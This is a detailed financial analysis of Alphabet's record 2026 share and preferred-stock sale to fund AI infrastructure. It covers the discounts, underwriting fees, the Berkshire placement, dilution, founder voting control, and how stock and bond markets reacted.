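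Large share sales usually need a discount because the company is selling far more stock at once than investors would normally buy at the current price. An investor who wants only a few shares can buy them on the exchange, so the offering has to be cheaper to attract that investor. Buyers also risk a fall in the price when others resell their new shares. A fund that wants a very large number of shares may accept a smaller discount, because buying them on the exchange would push up the price.

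The discount also makes it less likely that the banks will have to resell the shares at a loss.

Alphabet's discount was slightly smaller than usual by one historical measure. In 2003 the finance researcher Shane Corwin found that listed US companies underpriced new shares by about 2.2% on average in the 1980s and 1990s, and that larger offerings tended to be more underpriced. Alphabet's offering was very large in dollars, but it increased the number of shares by only about 0.4%, so one might expect a fairly small discount.

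The 1.84% figure leaves out the fall in the share price between the announcement and the pricing. Compared with the June 1 close, public investors got a discount of about 5.6%, close to Berkshire's 6.5%. Some of the share price's fall may have been unrelated to the sale.

### Demand and the other buyers

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, wrote on X that investors had ordered more than the company was offering, according to *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). Alphabet decided to sell 20% more ordinary shares and 12% more preferred stock than it had planned, which supports his claim.

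The banks exercised their options in full, but this is weaker evidence of demand. It suggests that for the first few days the stock stayed above the price they paid for the extra shares ($351.74 for Class A), but not that investors wanted many more shares.

Alphabet's announcements don't disclose the size of the order book, the number of investors, or how the banks divided the shares among pension funds, mutual funds, hedge funds and individuals. Without the order total, it is impossible to tell whether demand was slightly more than Alphabet needed or several times as much. For the bond sales, by contrast, the press reported order totals within days.

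Investors' later filings can't fill this gap. Large US investment managers report their holdings every quarter, but the reports don't separate stock bought in an offering from stock bought on the exchange, as with Berkshire's extra shares. The London Company bought the preferred stock for its income strategy, but it could have done so in the offering or on the exchange.

The offering set a record, though sources differ on which one. Davis Polk, citing the data company LSEG, calls the two underwritten sales together the largest US follow-on offering ever, meaning a sale of new stock by a company that is already listed. Dina calls the full $85 billion raise the largest equity offering in history, ahead of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras's in 2010. But that total includes the $40 billion ATM programme, which Alphabet had not yet used. Alphabet sold roughly $50 billion in June, less than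 the roughly $70 billion Petrobras raised.

### The banks and their fees

Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley each underwrote 15% of the ordinary shares, or $2.7 billion each before the options. Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Wells Fargo took 5% each. Another 23 banks shared the remaining 30%, with the smallest eight taking 0.125% each. These percentages show how much each bank committed to buy from Alphabet, not which investors ended up with the shares.

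The banks earned their fee by paying Alphabet slightly less than the public price. For each Class A share, they paid $351.74 and charged investors $355.20, keeping $3.46. The fee on the Series A preferred stock was $0.4867 per $50 depositary share, according to its prospectus (Alphabet, 2026), and the Series B fee was the same. Each fee was 0.97% of the public price.

| Sale | Amount | Banks' fee | Percentage |
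|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares, including the options | $20.7 billion | $201 million | 0.97% |
| Preferred stock, including the options | $19.25 billion | $187 million | 0.97% |
| **Both underwritten sales** | **$39.95 billion** | **$389 million** | **0.97%** |
| ATM programme, if Alphabet sells the full amount | $40 billion | up to $200 million | up to 0.5% |

If the banks divided the fee in proportion to their commitments, each of the three lead banks earned about $30 million from the ordinary shares. They may have earned more, because lead banks often receive extra for managing a sale.

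The ATM commission is lower because the managers normally take less risk. Alphabet apparently sold $12.4 billion of stock through the programme between July and September, which would have earned the managers up to $62 million.

Goldman also arranged the Berkshire placement, but Alphabet didn't mention a fee for that in its announcement. Some of the underwriters or their affiliates also sold Alphabet the capped calls, so they received part of the $1.0 billion it spent on them. That money isn't comparable to a fee, because the options could cost the banks much more if Alphabet's shares rise.

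A fee of 0.97% is low for a share sale, although it is about 20 times the rate Google paid Goldman in 2006. Banks commonly charge 7% for a mid-sized initial public offering in the United States. They charge large listed companies much less because investors already know these companies and can see what their shares are worth.

### Did Berkshire get a bargain?

Bloomberg Law describes Berkshire as an "anchor investor", one whose early commitment encourages others to buy. Berkshire has a reputation for refusing to overpay, so its purchase gave investors a reason to think that Alphabet wasn't selling because its shares were overpriced. Morningstar, for example, found the purchase reassuring.

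It's hard to tell how much Berkshire's purchase helped, because Alphabet announced it together with the rest of the raise. The stock fell about 4% the next day, but it might have fallen further without Berkshire. Alphabet increased the size of the offering, which is consistent with the theory that Berkshire's purchase attracted other investors, but they may simply have wanted Alphabet shares at a discount.

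Berkshire gave Alphabet some certainty. The placement would go ahead, subject to routine conditions, even if the public offering failed. Berkshire also committed to a fixed price of about $350 a share before anyone knew how the market would react to the biggest share sale in Alphabet's history. It would have had to pay that price even if the public offering had priced at $340.

How much Berkshire gained in return depends on which price one uses for comparison:

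| Compared with | Berkshire's discount | Value on its $10 billion purchase |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 close | 6.5% | about $695 million |
| June 2 close | 2.8% | about $290 million |
| Public offering price | 1.0% | about $100 million |

Comparing Berkshire's price with the June 1 price makes the deal look more generous to Berkshire than it was, because the June 1 price did not reflect the news that Alphabet was about to sell so much stock. The public offering price is a better guide to what Alphabet could have charged. If Berkshire had paid that price, Alphabet would have received about $100 million more.

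If Alphabet had instead sold the same shares through the underwriters, it would have received only about $2 million more after their fee than Berkshire paid, assuming the larger offering didn't require a bigger discount. Berkshire in effect got most of the money that would otherwise have gone to the banks.

Berkshire has sometimes demanded far better terms than it got from Alphabet. Semafor notes that Berkshire used to reserve its largest investments for takeovers and lucrative rescues of troubled companies. In 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman Sachs sold Berkshire $5 billion of preferred stock paying 10% a year and gave it the right to buy another $5 billion of ordinary shares at a fixed price. Alphabet didn't need rescuing, and Berkshire received ordinary shares with no special dividend.

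Berkshire's price was favorable but not extraordinary. Alphabet gave up about $100 million through the discount to guarantee $10 billion, which seems reasonable for a sale this large, even if the deal had little effect on other investors. By early July, Alphabet's stock had fallen below the price Berkshire paid, despite the discount.

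## How much did the sale dilute existing shareholders?

If Alphabet sells everything it announced in June, its share count will rise by about 2%. The ordinary shares it sold that month account for about a third of the increase. The rest will come from the preferred stock, which converts in 2029, and the ATM programme, so the total increase depends on Alphabet's share price.

### Counting the new shares

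On March 31, 2026, Alphabet had 12,116 million shares: 5,824 million Class A, 5,456 million Class C and 836 million Class B. Class B shares do not trade on an exchange and mostly belong to the founders. (The share prospectus gives a total of 12,284 million shares after the public offering, but its own figures for the three classes add up to 12,166 million.)

In June Alphabet sold 58.6 million shares to the public, including those covered by the banks' options, and 28.6 million to Berkshire. These 87.1 million shares increased Alphabet's share count by 0.72%.

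The 19.25 million preferred shares will convert into between 43.6 and 54.5 million ordinary shares, with fewer issued if the share price is high. Selling the full $40 billion under the ATM programme at June's offering prices would add another 113 million. The table shows the total if the share price stays at the June level, falls by 30% or rises by 50%. It assumes that Alphabet sells all the ATM shares, and the preferred stock converts, at the price in each column.

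| New shares (millions) | Price falls 30% | Price unchanged | Price rises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public offering | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Berkshire placement | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Preferred stock, on conversion | 54.5 | 54.5 | 43.6 |
| Shares received from the capped calls | 0 | 0 | −7.3 |
| ATM programme | 161.7 | 113.2 | 75.4 |
| **Total** | **303** | **255** | **199** |
| Increase in the share count | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

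If the share price did not change, an investor who owned 1% of Alphabet before the raise would own about 0.98% afterwards. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the ATM programme.

Dilution is currently on track to fall between the figures in the first two columns. Alphabet probably sold about 36 million shares under the programme in the third quarter. If it sold the remaining $27.6 billion at the October 29 closing price of $283.82, the whole raise would add about 275 million shares, or 2.3%. Alphabet could also stop early and issue fewer shares.

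Alphabet could dilute shareholders slightly more by paying the preferred dividends in shares instead of cash. Doing so for all three years would take about 10 million shares at the June price, less than 0.1% of the total.

Paying employees in shares dilutes shareholders by a similar amount every year. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Alphabet would issue about 110 million shares to employees in a year, more than the 87 million it sold in June.

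### Owning less of a company with more cash

If Alphabet sells new shares for what they are worth, the cash it raises makes up for each holder's smaller percentage of the company. Someone who owned 1% before a $50 billion sale at $355 a share would own 0.988% afterwards. The company would be worth $4.35 trillion instead of $4.30 trillion, so the stake would still be worth $43 billion.

Even if Alphabet sold the shares too cheaply, the loss was small because it sold so few. If each share was worth $433, as Morningstar estimates, the sale of ordinary shares cost existing shareholders around 57 cents a share, or 0.13% of that value.

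The return Alphabet earns on the money matters more. Shareholders gain only if it exceeds what they could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Suppose that is 9% a year, the middle of the 8–10% range used earlier for Alphabet's cost of equity. A $50 billion investment would then have to earn $4.5 billion a year, after tax and the cost of replacing old equipment, to be worth what it cost.

If the $50 billion investment earned 6%, or $3 billion a year indefinitely, investors who require a 9% return would value it at $33.3 billion ($3 billion ÷ 0.09), and shareholders would lose about $1.36 a share. If it earned 12%, it would be worth $66.7 billion, and shareholders would gain about $1.36 a share.

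### The return needed to keep earnings per share level

Earnings per share, a year's profit divided by the number of shares, is an easier test. The sale lowers earnings per share unless the money raised brings in enough profit to pay the preferred dividends and earn as much on each new share as Alphabet would have earned per share without the sale.

Losses on investments in other companies reduced Alphabet's earnings by 55 cents a share, to $2.12, in the third quarter of 2026, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Without those losses, Alphabet would have earned $2.67 a share, or $10.68 at an annual rate.

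Alphabet needs $0.93 billion of profit a year to earn $10.68 on each of the 87.1 million new ordinary shares, and another $1.2 billion to cover the preferred dividends. Those dividends already appear in the accounts. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives third-quarter profit as $26.47 billion, of which $26.17 billion was available to ordinary shareholders.

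When the preferred stock converts, its dividends end but the number of ordinary shares rises. Counting both the dividends and the converted shares for the same period would therefore overstate the cost.

| Extra profit needed each year, after tax | Until May 2029 | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| For the 87.1 million ordinary shares | $0.93 billion | $0.93 billion |
| For the preferred stock | $1.20 billion | $0.47–0.58 billion |
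| **Total** | **$2.13 billion** | **$1.40–1.51 billion** |
| Return on $50 billion | 4.3% | 2.8–3.0% |

The break-even return is therefore about 4.3% a year after tax, or 5.3% before tax at Alphabet's recent 19% tax rate. Alphabet had only $48.5 billion left after fees and the capped calls, which raises the after-tax figure to 4.4%.

The return needed after conversion will be higher if Alphabet's existing business keeps growing, because the new shareholders will also benefit from that growth. If earnings reached $16 a share by 2029, Alphabet would need an extra $2.1–2.3 billion a year to earn as much on each new share, a return of 4.2–4.5% on $50 billion.

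Alphabet could offset most of the dilution by saving the $48.5 billion instead of building anything with it. Its savings earned about 4.4% a year before tax in the first quarter, or 3.6% after tax. At that rate, the $48.5 billion would earn $1.7 billion a year. That is about $0.4 billion less than Alphabet would need to keep earnings per share unchanged, so annual earnings per share would be about 3 cents lower.

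Data centers have to bring in much more cash than the same money in savings would, because they wear out. If $50 billion of buildings and equipment lasted eight years on average, depreciation would be $6.25 billion a year. The data centers would have to earn about $8.9 billion a year after running costs to cover depreciation, tax and the extra $2.13 billion of profit.

Recent growth suggests Alphabet can earn the additional pre-tax profit it needs to offset the dilution from the June sale, about $0.7 billion each quarter. Google Cloud's operating profit, after depreciation, was $11.1 billion in the third quarter, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier. But that increase also depended on far more than $50 billion of investment. Alphabet's capex was $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and some of the data centers it paid for are probably still unfinished.

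Keeping earnings per share level is also not enough to protect existing shareholders from a loss in value. In the earlier example, a 6% return would raise earnings per share by about 7 cents a year but leave each share worth $1.36 less. This can happen because Alphabet's current profit per share is only about 3% of its June share price, and buyers paid that price for future growth.

Anat Ashkenazi told investors in June that Alphabet guided its spending by return on invested capital, which is profit as a percentage of the money tied up in a business. She didn't give a target or an estimate for the new data centers, so investors can't tell whether Alphabet expects them to earn more than 9%.

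### Buying at $174 and selling at $353

Alphabet spent $346 billion buying back its own shares from 2016 to 2025, according to annual figures in Equibles' *GOOGL · Alphabet Inc. · Share Buybacks*. Annual spending rose from $3.7 billion in 2016 to a peak of $62.2 billion in 2024. Rallies' *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion to Fund AI Infrastructure, Reversing Buybacks* puts the resulting fall in the share count at about 13% from its 2019 peak.

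If a shareholder kept the same number of shares throughout that decline, their stake in the company grew by about 15%. The June raise would reduce that larger stake by about 2%.

Some of Alphabet's buybacks only offset shares it issued to employees, so the share count fell by less than the number of shares bought. In the first half of 2025, Alphabet bought back 164 million shares and issued 57 million, which offset about a third of the purchases.

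Alphabet slowed its buybacks in the second half of 2025 and then stopped them. By the end of June 2026 it had more shares outstanding than at the end of 2024, because its share count rose more in the first half of 2026 than it had fallen in 2025.

| Period | Spent on buybacks | Shares at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $62.2 billion | 12,211 million |
| January–June 2025 | $28.3 billion | 12,104 million |
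| July–December 2025 | $17.4 billion | 12,088 million |
| January–June 2026 | none | 12,230 million |

Alphabet spent $45.7 billion on buybacks in 2025, almost as much as the $49.5 billion it received in June 2026. If it had kept the money, it could have avoided most of the June sale, the banks' fees and the preferred dividends. Webull called the switch from buying shares to selling them a "dramatic reversal" and pointed out that the buybacks had provided steady demand for the stock.

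The best argument against concern about dilution is the price Alphabet got for its shares. In the first half of 2025, it bought back 164 million shares at an average of about $174 each, spending $28.6 billion including related costs. A year later, it sold 87 million ordinary shares at about $353 each, raising $30.7 billion, slightly more than it had spent on the buybacks. Shareholders who stayed throughout came out well ahead, at the expense of those who had sold to Alphabet in 2025.

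Alphabet didn't necessarily plan to buy low and sell high. If its managers had known in early 2025 how much they would spend on data centers, they might have kept the cash, and the share price could just as easily have fallen. The comparison also covers only half a year of buybacks. Still, these trades don't fit the common complaint that companies buy their shares at high prices and sell them at low ones.

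Alphabet can resume buybacks without new board approval. At the end of June 2026, it had $69.5 billion left of the $70 billion its board approved in April 2025, which has no expiry date. But Alphabet warned in its prospectus that it might have to suspend buybacks while selling shares, including under the ATM programme. It would also make little sense to pay banks to sell new shares while buying back old ones.

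### The founders keep control

The raise barely changed who controls Alphabet. Each Class B share has ten votes, compared with one for a Class A share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own about 89% of the Class B shares, which gave them 52.7% of all votes in April.

About half of the new ordinary shares are non-voting Class C, so the raise dilutes votes less than ownership. If Alphabet completes the raise at the June price and splits the at-the-market sales evenly between Class A and Class C, it will add about 127 million Class A shares, including those from the preferred stock. Total votes would rise from 14,184 million to about 14,311 million. An existing Class A shareholder would lose about 0.9% of their voting power, compared with 2.1% of their ownership.

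| Page and Brin's share of the votes | |
|---|---|
| Before the raise | 52.7% |
| After the June sales of ordinary shares | 52.5% |
| After the Series A preferred stock converts | 52.4% |
| After the full ATM programme, half in Class A | 52.2% |
| If all the ATM shares are Class A | 52.0% |

These figures assume the founders keep all their shares. Alphabet would have to issue about 764 million Class A shares, six times as many as in the raise, before Page and Brin together fell below half the votes. At the June price, those shares would bring in about $271 billion.

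The founders could lose their majority much sooner by selling their own stock, because a Class B share has ten votes but normally becomes a Class A share, with one vote, when its owner sells it. After the full raise, they could sell about 58 million Class B shares, or 8% of their holding, before dropping to half of the votes. Before the raise, they could have sold about 69 million.

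## How did stock investors react?

Alphabet's shares fell 3.9% on June 2, the first trading day after it announced the raise, while the overall market barely moved. The shares recovered nearly half of that loss by the end of the week. By late October they were about 25% below their price before the announcement, but the share sale can explain only a small part of that decline.

### The first week of trading

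Bloomberg Law was reporting the raise by 5:13 p.m. in New York on Monday, June 1, about an hour after the stock market closed, so that day's closing prices don't reflect the news. Class C shares closed at $372.58, according to figures in Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Class A shares closed at about $376.50, judging by the 3.9% fall that Kiplinger's *Alphabet Sits Out Tuesday's Tech Stock Surge* (2026) reported for the next day.

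| Date | Class A close | Change | Nasdaq index | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | about $376.50 | – | – | – |
| June 2 | $361.85 | −3.9% | 0.0% | −3.9 |
| June 3 | $357.94 | −1.1% | −0.3% | −0.8 |
| June 4 | about $372.20 | +4.0% | −0.1% | +4.1 |
| June 5 | $368.53 | −1.0% | – | – |

The June 3 index figure, from Nayar (2026), is for the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies. The June 2 and 4 figures are for the Nasdaq composite, which covers nearly all the stocks on the exchange. Alphabet is a large part of both indexes, so comparing it with them slightly understates how differently Alphabet's shares moved from other stocks.

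The June 3 price comes from Traders Union's *Alphabet declines amid $80 billion share issuance and AI investments* (2026). The article dates the price June 4, but the 1.08% fall it reports matches a June 3 close. StatMuse (2026) lists the June 5 price. The June 4 price follows from that price and the 0.98% fall that Barchart's *Alphabet Cl A (GOOGL)* reports for June 5.

By Thursday, June 4, Alphabet's stock was only about 1.1% below its price before the announcement, or 0.8% after allowing for the small fall in the indexes. Investors who had bought Class A shares in the offering at $355.20 were up almost 4% by Friday's close.

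The fall on June 2 reduced Alphabet's market value by about $175 billion, more than twice the $80 billion equity raise it had announced and 3.5 times the $50 billion of equity it sold in June. But from June 1 to June 4, the loss was only about $35 billion after adjusting for the overall market's movement.

Alphabet's value fell by $175 billion on the first day, more than the share sale's direct cost could explain. Even if Alphabet had sold $80 billion of shares at a fair price and then wasted all the money, its existing shareholders would have lost only about $80 billion. Investors must therefore have been reacting to something besides that cost, or the price had temporarily fallen too far.

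### Comparison with other share sales

Economists usually study reactions like this with event studies. They take a company's return around an announcement, subtract the return expected from the market's movement, and average the result over many companies. Averaging matters because other news also affects each company's shares, and much of that effect cancels out in a large sample.

In 1986 Paul Asquith and David Mullins published one of the best-known event studies of share sales, covering American companies from 1963 to 1981. It found that shares in industrial companies fell by close to 3% on average over two days. Later studies tend to find smaller falls. A 2007 survey by Eckbo, Masulis and Norli put the average for American industrial companies at about 2%, and a 2020 meta-analysis of results from many countries, by Veld, Verwijmeren and Zabolotnyuk, found an average fall of about 1%.

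Alphabet's 3.9% fall was therefore larger than average, though not extraordinary. It looks more unusual relative to the size of the sale. Asquith and Mullins found that industrial companies lost an average of 31 cents of market value for each dollar they planned to raise. Alphabet lost about $2.20 per dollar on June 2. The gap is wide largely because the $80 billion was less than 2% of Alphabet's market value, a far smaller share than most companies in these studies sold. With a sale that small, even an ordinary percentage fall would exceed the proceeds.

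That makes dilution a poor explanation for the fall. Asquith and Mullins found that larger offerings tended to cause larger falls, and on that basis Alphabet's shares should have done better than average. Investors may have seen the sale as a sign that the shares were overpriced, a theory that can apply to a sale of any size. They may also have believed that Alphabet was about to spend much more on data centers.

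The Berkshire placement makes the comparison harder still. In 1989 Karen Wruck found that share prices rose by about 4.5% on average when companies announced private placements, perhaps because a large investor had examined the company and put its own money in. The effect was probably weaker for Alphabet, which is much larger than most of those companies and already had Berkshire as a large shareholder. Still, Alphabet's announcement combined a kind of sale that usually lowers the share price with one that usually raises it, and a single day's return can't separate the two effects.

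Utilities were an exception in Asquith and Mullins' study, with their shares falling only about 1% on average. They sold shares regularly to pay for power stations and networks, so investors learned little from another sale. If AI companies start selling shares as routinely, investors may react less than they did to Alphabet's first sale in twenty years.

### Other reasons for the price to move

Alphabet's shares often move by several percent without a share sale. If news specific to the company typically moved its shares by 1.5% a day, the true effect of the announcement could plausibly be a fall of anywhere from 1% to 7%. On June 4 the shares rose as much as they had fallen on June 2, with no new information about the raise to explain it.

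The timing of the fall on June 2 is also hard to interpret. The raise had been public since the previous evening, and the shares fell by nearly 3% before the market opened. But by 11 a.m. Class C shares were down only 0.85%, according to an earlier edition of *Stock Market Update*. They then fell for the rest of the day and closed down 3.81%. Investors may have changed their minds about the news, or they may have sold to make room for shares they expected to buy at a lower price that evening.

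Some of the trading was hedging and didn't reflect opinions about Alphabet. If hedge funds using convertible arbitrage bought half of the $16.75 billion of preferred stock and shorted ordinary shares at the ratio in the earlier example, they would have had to sell about $6 billion of Alphabet's shares. Half of that would have been Class A shares, or about a third of their average daily trading, based on Google Finance's volume figure from September.

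The banks that sold Alphabet the capped calls probably had the opposite effect. Alphabet told investors that the banks' trades around the time of pricing could raise its share price or soften a fall. Neither the banks nor the hedge funds had to disclose how much they traded that week, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

A temporary excess of sellers would fit the table, which shows the shares falling until the day after the offering was priced and recovering on the day investors received their stock. But other news may also have moved the shares. On June 3, the United States and Iran exchanged fire, which pushed up oil prices and bond yields. The next day, investors grew more hopeful about an end to the war, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 1.7%, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends mixed as chip sell-off weighs on Nasdaq* (2026). Disappointing results from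 the chipmaker Broadcom held back the Nasdaq that day, and some of the money leaving chip stocks may have gone to Alphabet.

### Confidence or a warning?

Commentators disagreed about whether Alphabet's heavy AI spending would pay off. José Torres, an economist at Interactive Brokers, told Kiplinger that the announcement raised concerns about "high AI-related expenses against the backdrop of uncertain profitability profiles", but he thought confidence in the economy was offsetting those concerns in the wider market. AP's *Wall Street sets more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026) linked the fall in Alphabet's stock to doubts about whether the spending would pay off and to talk of a bubble in AI investment.

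Barton Crockett's prediction of negative free cash flow was a more specific warning, and it doesn't depend on guessing what the managers think of the share price. If a company's business no longer generates enough cash to cover its investments, shareholders depend on those investments earning a good return, and they may have to provide more money before they know whether they will. Traders Union also blamed the end of Alphabet's buybacks.

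Optimists pointed to demand for Alphabet's services and its stock. Barchart's *Alphabet's $80 Billion Offering* (2026) noted that Google Cloud had just had its best quarter ever and asked whether investors had initially misread the offering. Reuters saw the deal's larger final size as a sign of investor interest in companies expanding their AI infrastructure, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Morningstar expected much higher spending but still thought the shares were underpriced.

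Alphabet's strong balance sheet only partly supports the optimists. The company had more cash than debt, so investors could rule out the most alarming reason for selling shares, that nobody would lend to it. But the balance sheet doesn't show what the new data centers will earn. The larger deal size is also weak evidence, because Alphabet found the extra buyers only after its share price had dropped and at a further discount.

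Both camps could later point to Alphabet's results, which combined negative free cash flow with fast-growing profit at Google Cloud.

Most analysts stayed positive for months. On September 24, Google Finance listed 24 analysts recommending the stock, four neutral and none advising investors to sell. Their average price target was $428.88, 25% above that day's price. But analysts at banks and brokers seldom tell clients to sell, and this group did not predict what happened to the shares five weeks later.

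### Did shares in the other hyperscalers fall?

There is little evidence that investors also marked down Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle on June 2 because they expected those companies to sell shares next. *Stock Market Update* mentions weakness in some of the market's largest companies but doesn't attribute it to the prospect of more share sales.

The communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, fell 2.6%. Other companies in the sector probably fell too, because Alphabet could have caused the whole drop only if it made up about two thirds of the sector's value. A fund that tracks software companies lost 2.8%, but Briefing.com described that as a retreat from the high software shares had reached the day before.

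Shares of companies that supply data centers rose sharply that day. Coherent, Lumentum and Corning, which make optical parts for connecting servers, rose 13% to 18%, and an index of semiconductor companies gained 5.9%. Briefing.com attributed part of these gains to Alphabet's announcement, which made more orders likely. Utilities also rose, because data centers need a lot of electricity.

Other news also lifted technology stocks. Marvell, a maker of networking chips, rose 32.5% after Nvidia's chief executive called it the "next trillion-dollar company", and Hewlett Packard Enterprise reported excellent results. But the pattern suggests investors saw the raise mainly as news about how much Alphabet would spend, and expected its suppliers to benefit more than its shareholders.

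Worries about the hyperscalers as a group became clearer on June 25. Technology shares fell that day as investors worried about AI spending "and who foots the bill", according to The Standard's *Wall St ends mixed as tech megacap declines outweigh upbeat chip outlook*. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all lost between 0.5% and 3.5%. These worries apply to borrowing as well as share sales, so they still don't show that investors were preparing for a series of sales like Alphabet's.

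### The shares after the first week

| Date | Class A price | Compared with the $355.20 offering price |
|---|---|---|
| May 18 (record high) | $408.61 | +15% |
| June 1 | about $376.50 | +6% |
| June 5 | $368.53 | +4% |
| September 24 | $342.36 | −4% |
| October 28 | about $324.90 | −9% |
| October 29 | $283.82 | −20% |

Alphabet's shares had fallen 8% from their record before it announced the raise. They next fell sharply on June 22, by nearly 7% at one point. RTTNews' *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh* (2026) attributed this to AI staff leaving the company and to stronger competition. The shares ended the day about 5% lower, while the Nasdaq composite lost 1.3%, according to Particle.news' *Megacap Tech Sell-Off Drives Nasdaq and S&P Lower*. Alphabet trailed the market by about as much as it had on June 2. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also fell,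 and SpaceX, which had listed days earlier, dropped 16%.

June was a poor month for the whole market. *US stocks rally and claw back some of their losses for June* (Choe, 2026) described sharp swings in AI stocks as investors worried that they had become too expensive. By early July, Alphabet was trading below the price Berkshire had paid.

The sell-off got worse in mid-July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an AI model that was much cheaper to use than the best American ones. Investors feared that American AI companies would earn less and cut their spending. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that most of the losses were in chip stocks. Alphabet had fallen below Berkshire's price before Kimi K3 came out, so the model can't explain that drop. Alphabet's shares also dipped after its July results.

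The worst day came on October 29, when Class A shares fell 12.64% after third-quarter results missed analysts' expectations and again showed negative free cash flow. The drop erased roughly $500 billion of market value, nearly three times the loss on June 2. The ordinary shares that Alphabet had sold to the public and Berkshire for $30.7 billion were then worth about $6 billion less than that. By November 20, the Series A preferred stock, which tends to follow the ordinary shares, had lost another 4% since the end of October, so the ordinary shares probably had not recovered.

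The ATM programme added only slightly to the supply of shares during these months. Alphabet sold an average of about $190 million of stock per trading day in the third quarter, while investors traded about $8.5 billion of Class A shares alone on a typical day.

Alphabet lost about $1.1 trillion of market value from June 1 to October 29. It had raised about $62 billion from new shares and preferred stock by the end of September. Even if it had wasted all of that money, that would explain only about a twentieth of the loss. The share sale may have mattered more as an early sign that spending would exceed cash flow, but in that case investors were reacting to the spending and would probably have reacted similarly if Alphabet had borrowed the money.

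## How did bond investors react?

Alphabet's bonds weakened after the company announced the share sale, even though selling shares normally makes a company's debt safer. The average spread on highly rated US technology bonds rose from 0.74 percentage points at the end of May to 0.79 in late June. The rise was very small, and Alphabet's sale was only one of several possible causes. Technology bonds fell further in July.

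### Why new shares should help bondholders

When a company loses money, its shareholders bear the loss first. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 and owes $60. If the assets lose half their value, only $50 is left, and the lenders lose $10. If the company had first sold $20 of new shares and kept the cash, it would have $70 left and could repay its debt in full. The new shareholders' money protects the lenders, who give up nothing in return.

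Alphabet's lenders were already so well protected that another $50 billion from shareholders made little difference. The company owed about $100 billion and its shares were worth about $4.3 trillion, so the business could have lost about 98% of its value before it was worth less than its debt.

The sale gave Alphabet more room to borrow before risking a credit downgrade. Before June, it could have added about $195 billion of net debt without reaching the level at which S&P might downgrade it. The $48.5 billion it kept after fees and the capped calls raised that amount to roughly $243 billion, assuming S&P treats all the preferred stock as equity.

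Research on other companies doesn't give a clear prediction. In 1987 Avner Kalay and Adam Shimrat found that bond prices tended to fall when companies announced share sales, which suggests that investors took the sales as bad news about the business. But in 2009 William Elliott, Andrew Prevost and Ramesh Rao found that bondholders gained on average.

### How small were the moves in June?

The June figures come from Bloomberg's report *Tech Equity Sales Renew AI Debt-Binge Worries*. 高's *AI基建“吞金”无底洞*, a summary of that report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that Alphabet's bonds weakened after news of the share sale and that some people in the market blamed worries about how much money the company would need for AI. The summary doesn't give the size of the move, so the average for technology bonds is the best available guide.

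That average rose by 0.05 percentage points, or five basis points. If investors started to demand 5.05% on a ten-year bond that pays 5% a year and trades at its face value of $1,000, its price would fall to about $996.10. The owner would lose $3.90, about four weeks' interest, but would still receive the full $1,000 at maturity if the company didn't default. A $1,000 holding of Alphabet's Class A shares lost ten times as much on June 2 alone.

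The change would also have added very little to Alphabet's borrowing costs. An extra five basis points on $10 billion of new bonds comes to $5 million a year in interest.

Credit default swaps are another measure of how risky investors think a company's debt is. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. A chart from the Japanese bank MUFG (2026) appears to show five-year swaps on Alphabet costing about 57 basis points on July 17, judging by the credit rating beside that figure. At that price, insuring $10 million of Alphabet's bonds would have cost about $57,000 a year. An index of swaps on investment-grade companies cost 51 basis points.

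On the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a fee of 57 basis points would cover a default risk of just under 1% a year. Investors almost certainly thought the real risk was lower, because sellers of swaps want a profit for taking the risk and companies rated as highly as Alphabet have very rarely defaulted within five years.

The swap fee may also have risen for reasons unrelated to Alphabet's finances. MUFG noted that banks and large investors increasingly use swaps to hedge their exposure to the hyperscalers, because swaps are easier to trade than the bonds. A bank that has lent to several data center projects might buy protection on Alphabet without expecting it to default. S&P's market analysts found that swaps on the major hyperscalers had been doing slightly worse than the index since late 2025, months before the share sale.

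### More protection or more debt?

Bond investors disagreed about what the sale meant. Anthony Woodside, who runs part of the US bond business at L&G Asset Management, told Bloomberg that bondholders tend to welcome equity raises because they expect the company's balance sheet to deteriorate more slowly. He thought they were wrong here because the companies were selling shares in addition to borrowing rather than instead of it. Tom Murphy, head of investment-grade credit at Columbia Threadneedle, took the share sales as a sign that capital spending would keep rising.

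Arvind Narayanan, who helps lead investment-grade credit at Vanguard, called the share sales a very positive signal for bondholders. He reasoned that managers willing to dilute their shareholders must have been confident in their AI plans.

The earlier example shows how Woodside could be right even though new shares protect lenders. Suppose the company sells $20 of shares, borrows another $40 and spends all $60 on new data centers. It now has assets of $160 and debts of $100. If the assets lose half their value, lenders get back 80% of their money, compared with 83% if the company had neither sold the shares nor borrowed more. With $20 of new shares, the company could borrow $30 without raising its ratio of debt to assets, but borrowing more than that would leave lenders worse off.

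For Alphabet, a rough version of this test is whether the announcement led investors to expect more than $50 billion of extra spending that the company's own cash flow couldn't cover. If so, they should also have expected Alphabet to end up with more net debt despite the share sale. In July Alphabet raised the top of its 2026 capex forecast by only $15 billion, but investors were also considering 2027 and beyond, for which Alphabet had given no figures.

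Narayanan's conclusion is easier to defend than his reason for it. Managers might also sell shares because they think the shares are overpriced or because they want someone else to bear the risk, and neither motive shows confidence. But the money protects lenders whatever the motive, as long as Alphabet doesn't use it to support much more borrowing.

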